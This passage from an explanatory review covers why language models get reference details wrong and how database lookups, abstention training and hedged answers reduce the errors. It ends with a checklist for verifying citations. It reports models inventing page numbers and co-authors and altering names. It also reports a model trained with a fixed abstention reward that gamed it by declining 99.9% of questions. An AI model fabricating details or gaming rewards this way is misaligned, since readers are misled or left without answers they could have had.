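Search results can also contradict one another. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 144 questions about changing facts. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro answered wrongly, they reran the model with only the pages that contained the answer, then added the other retrieved pages. The main problem was that models that had answered correctly from the right pages alone gave wrong answers once the others were added.

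In a controlled version, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from the right documents, 64.6% when the researchers added outdated pages, and 55.6% when they also added pages about similar but different matters. When they swapped the dates on the right and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. The models were evidently using a page's date to judge its reliability. This could cause errors in publication years, because pages about one paper may show the dates of different versions. Nobody has tested this with references. Hu and colleagues' questions also include some that their writers had revised until leading models failed.

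Models can also alter what they find. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, 6.7% of the results had wrong values in some field. Claude made up page numbers when it had none, and changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. It might replace an unexpected year with a more typical one for the same reason, although Szeider gives no example of that.

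### Copying the fields from a database

Szeider compared web search with two ways of using DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. In one, Claude searched DBLP and wrote the reference itself. In the other, Claude only chose the record, and software copied it into a file without passing the text through the model.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, Claude writes | DBLP, software copies |
|---|---|---|---|
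| Every field correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong values | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The result in the last column is partly built in, because Szeider scored the results against DBLP's own records. The middle column is more informative. Given a clean record, Claude left out details but didn't get any wrong, which suggests that wrong values arise mostly when a model has to fill a gap or extract a field from an untidy page. No method did much to prevent citations of the wrong paper, because some descriptions fitted several papers.

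Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger experiment with clibib, a program they wrote that fetches a publication's record given its DOI, web address or title. It uses the reference manager Zotero, which draws on publishers' records and databases such as DBLP and PubMed. If Zotero finds nothing, clibib tries Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit their DOI records.

They tried two arrangements. In the single-stage version, the model had web search and clibib together, decided what to look up, and wrote a new reference. In the two-stage version, software fetched the database record for the model's original reference and checked that the titles were similar enough. The model then received both versions, without search tools, and with instructions to use the database's values if the titles matched and keep its own reference if they didn't.

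The two-stage version raised the share of correct fields by 8.0 points, to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%.

| Model | Fields correct at first | Single-stage | Two-stage | Correct fields spoiled, single-stage | Correct fields spoiled, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
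| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not possible | 94.9% | – | 1.0% |

Overall, the two-stage version introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage version. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to comparing two references field by field being simpler than searching, choosing a paper and revising at once. That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The single-stage models wrote each reference afresh, and a field that a model gets right 95% of the time will come out wrong in one rerun in 20 without any new tool. Rao and Callison-Burch don't report a second run of the original prompt, which would have shown how much of the 4.8% was ordinary variation. The two-stage software also looked up each paper by the address, DOI or title in the benchmark, while the single-stage models had to find these themselves.

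The experiment gives weaker evidence about wrong dates than its overall gain suggests. In the single-stage version, the year improved by only 0.9 points, compared with 19.1 for the issue number and 9.0 for the volume. This version corrected 1,277 errors, of which 924 were fields the model had left out. It corrected 49.2% of omissions but only 18.1% of the values labelled "fabricated". The two-stage version did better on fabricated values, by 22 points for GPT-5 and 32 for Claude.

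With database records, the result still depends on the model. Models given records from the same lookup finished between 87.2% and 94.9%. Claude filled 32.2% of its omissions in the two-stage version, compared with 42.6% in the single-stage version.

Another concern is that Rao and Callison-Burch used Zotero to build the answer key. They point out that gains were larger in the three subjects where they cross-checked the key against DBLP or PubMed (9.8 points) than in materials science, where they didn't (2.8 points). But DBLP contained only 22 of the 250 quantum-computing papers, so much of the key in those subjects had no independent check.

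### Training models to leave out what they don't know

Some papers aren't in any database, so a lookup can't find their dates. For these, the model would have to leave the year blank or mark it as uncertain, which models rarely do unprompted. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt stated heavy penalties for errors and the models' error rates were above 10%. Of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues asked for references, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined at least 3% of the time.

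Training can change this. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They gave a right answer 1 point, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, the same scoring as a penalty of 1 in the earlier discussion of tests. For comparison, they trained another copy that scored −1 for anything except a right answer. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions.

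| Training | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Rewards only right answers | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Doesn't penalise uncertainty | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

With documents, abstaining reduced right answers by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 28.9 points. At that rate, abstention is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The loss was much larger on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where right answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0%. Obscure publication dates may be more like that case.

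The results also suggest that the model can partly tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it had learned to abstain at random, right and wrong answers would have fallen by the same proportion. Instead, it gave 15% fewer right answers and 61% fewer wrong ones than the copy trained for accuracy.

*KARL* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to abstain reduced false answers by 38.6% and improved accuracy by 4.0%, compared with a model that received only a prompt. When Wei and colleagues' model answered with documents, it also gave more right answers than its untrained version, though fewer than the copy trained for accuracy. When it answered from memory, it gave slightly fewer right answers than the untrained version.

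The size of the reward for abstaining matters. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained it from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it declined 99.9% of the questions. This was probably because abstaining earned a small but certain reward, while earning more required learning to search.

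They got better results by setting the reward separately for each question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

Here p is how often the model answered that question correctly before this training, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.21 points if p is 30% and 0.02 if p is 90%, so abstaining is the better choice only when the model would be right less than about one time in four. The method also adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely. In a model first trained on examples of good searches, right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%, and the model declined 19.2% of the questions.

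None of these studies trained a model to leave one field of a reference blank. A developer could adapt Wei and colleagues' scoring to give each field its own points, so a correct title would still earn credit when the year was missing.

Instead of leaving a date blank, a model can give a vaguer one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method that splits a model's text into separate claims, asks the model how confident it is in each, and replaces doubtful claims with the most specific version that passes a chosen confidence threshold. Across five models, this gave a better balance between accuracy and detail than deleting the doubtful claims. In the opening example, where the model gave 2017 a probability of 57% and 2018 a probability of 35%, "2017 or 2018" would have a probability of 92%. The method needs no training, but it relies mainly on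 the model's stated confidence, and a reference format has room for only one year.

### Checking a reference list

Readers who have to use a model-written reference list can't rely on the model's assurance that it is correct. Chen and colleagues make the strong claim that models relying on memory "cannot distinguish confident recall from confident fabrication". Models do have some internal signal of error, but in Kumaran and colleagues' test Gemma still approved most of its own wrong answers.

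A link beside the year is also weak evidence that the year is right. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that a link-checking tool cut the share of dead links to under 1%. But a working link doesn't show that the citation's details are right. The lawyers in the Concord case opened a working link and still missed the wrong title and authors.

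1. Look up the title and the DOI separately, and make sure that they lead to the same paper.
2. Compare the authors, venue and year next. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend these three because they tend to fail together when the model has given another paper's details.
3. Check the year and venue as a pair, and allow for preprints. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, counts a year as wrong only if it falls outside the normal variation between versions.
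4. Read the whole author list. Among references that Topaz and colleagues could trace to a real paper through the identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% but the authors in only 51.7%, usually because the model had invented the co-authors after a correct first author.
5. Use Crossref for anything with a DOI, PubMed for medicine, DBLP for computer science and arXiv for preprints. *HALLMARK* also queries OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another general catalogue.
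6. Don't conclude from a failed search that the paper is invented. *Testing Our Foundations* attributes some failures to gaps in the databases or unusual formatting, and its reviewers also searched publishers' pages and the web. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 14.7% of lookups for recent papers found no record.
7. When the record turns up, export the reference from the database instead of asking the model to correct its own version.
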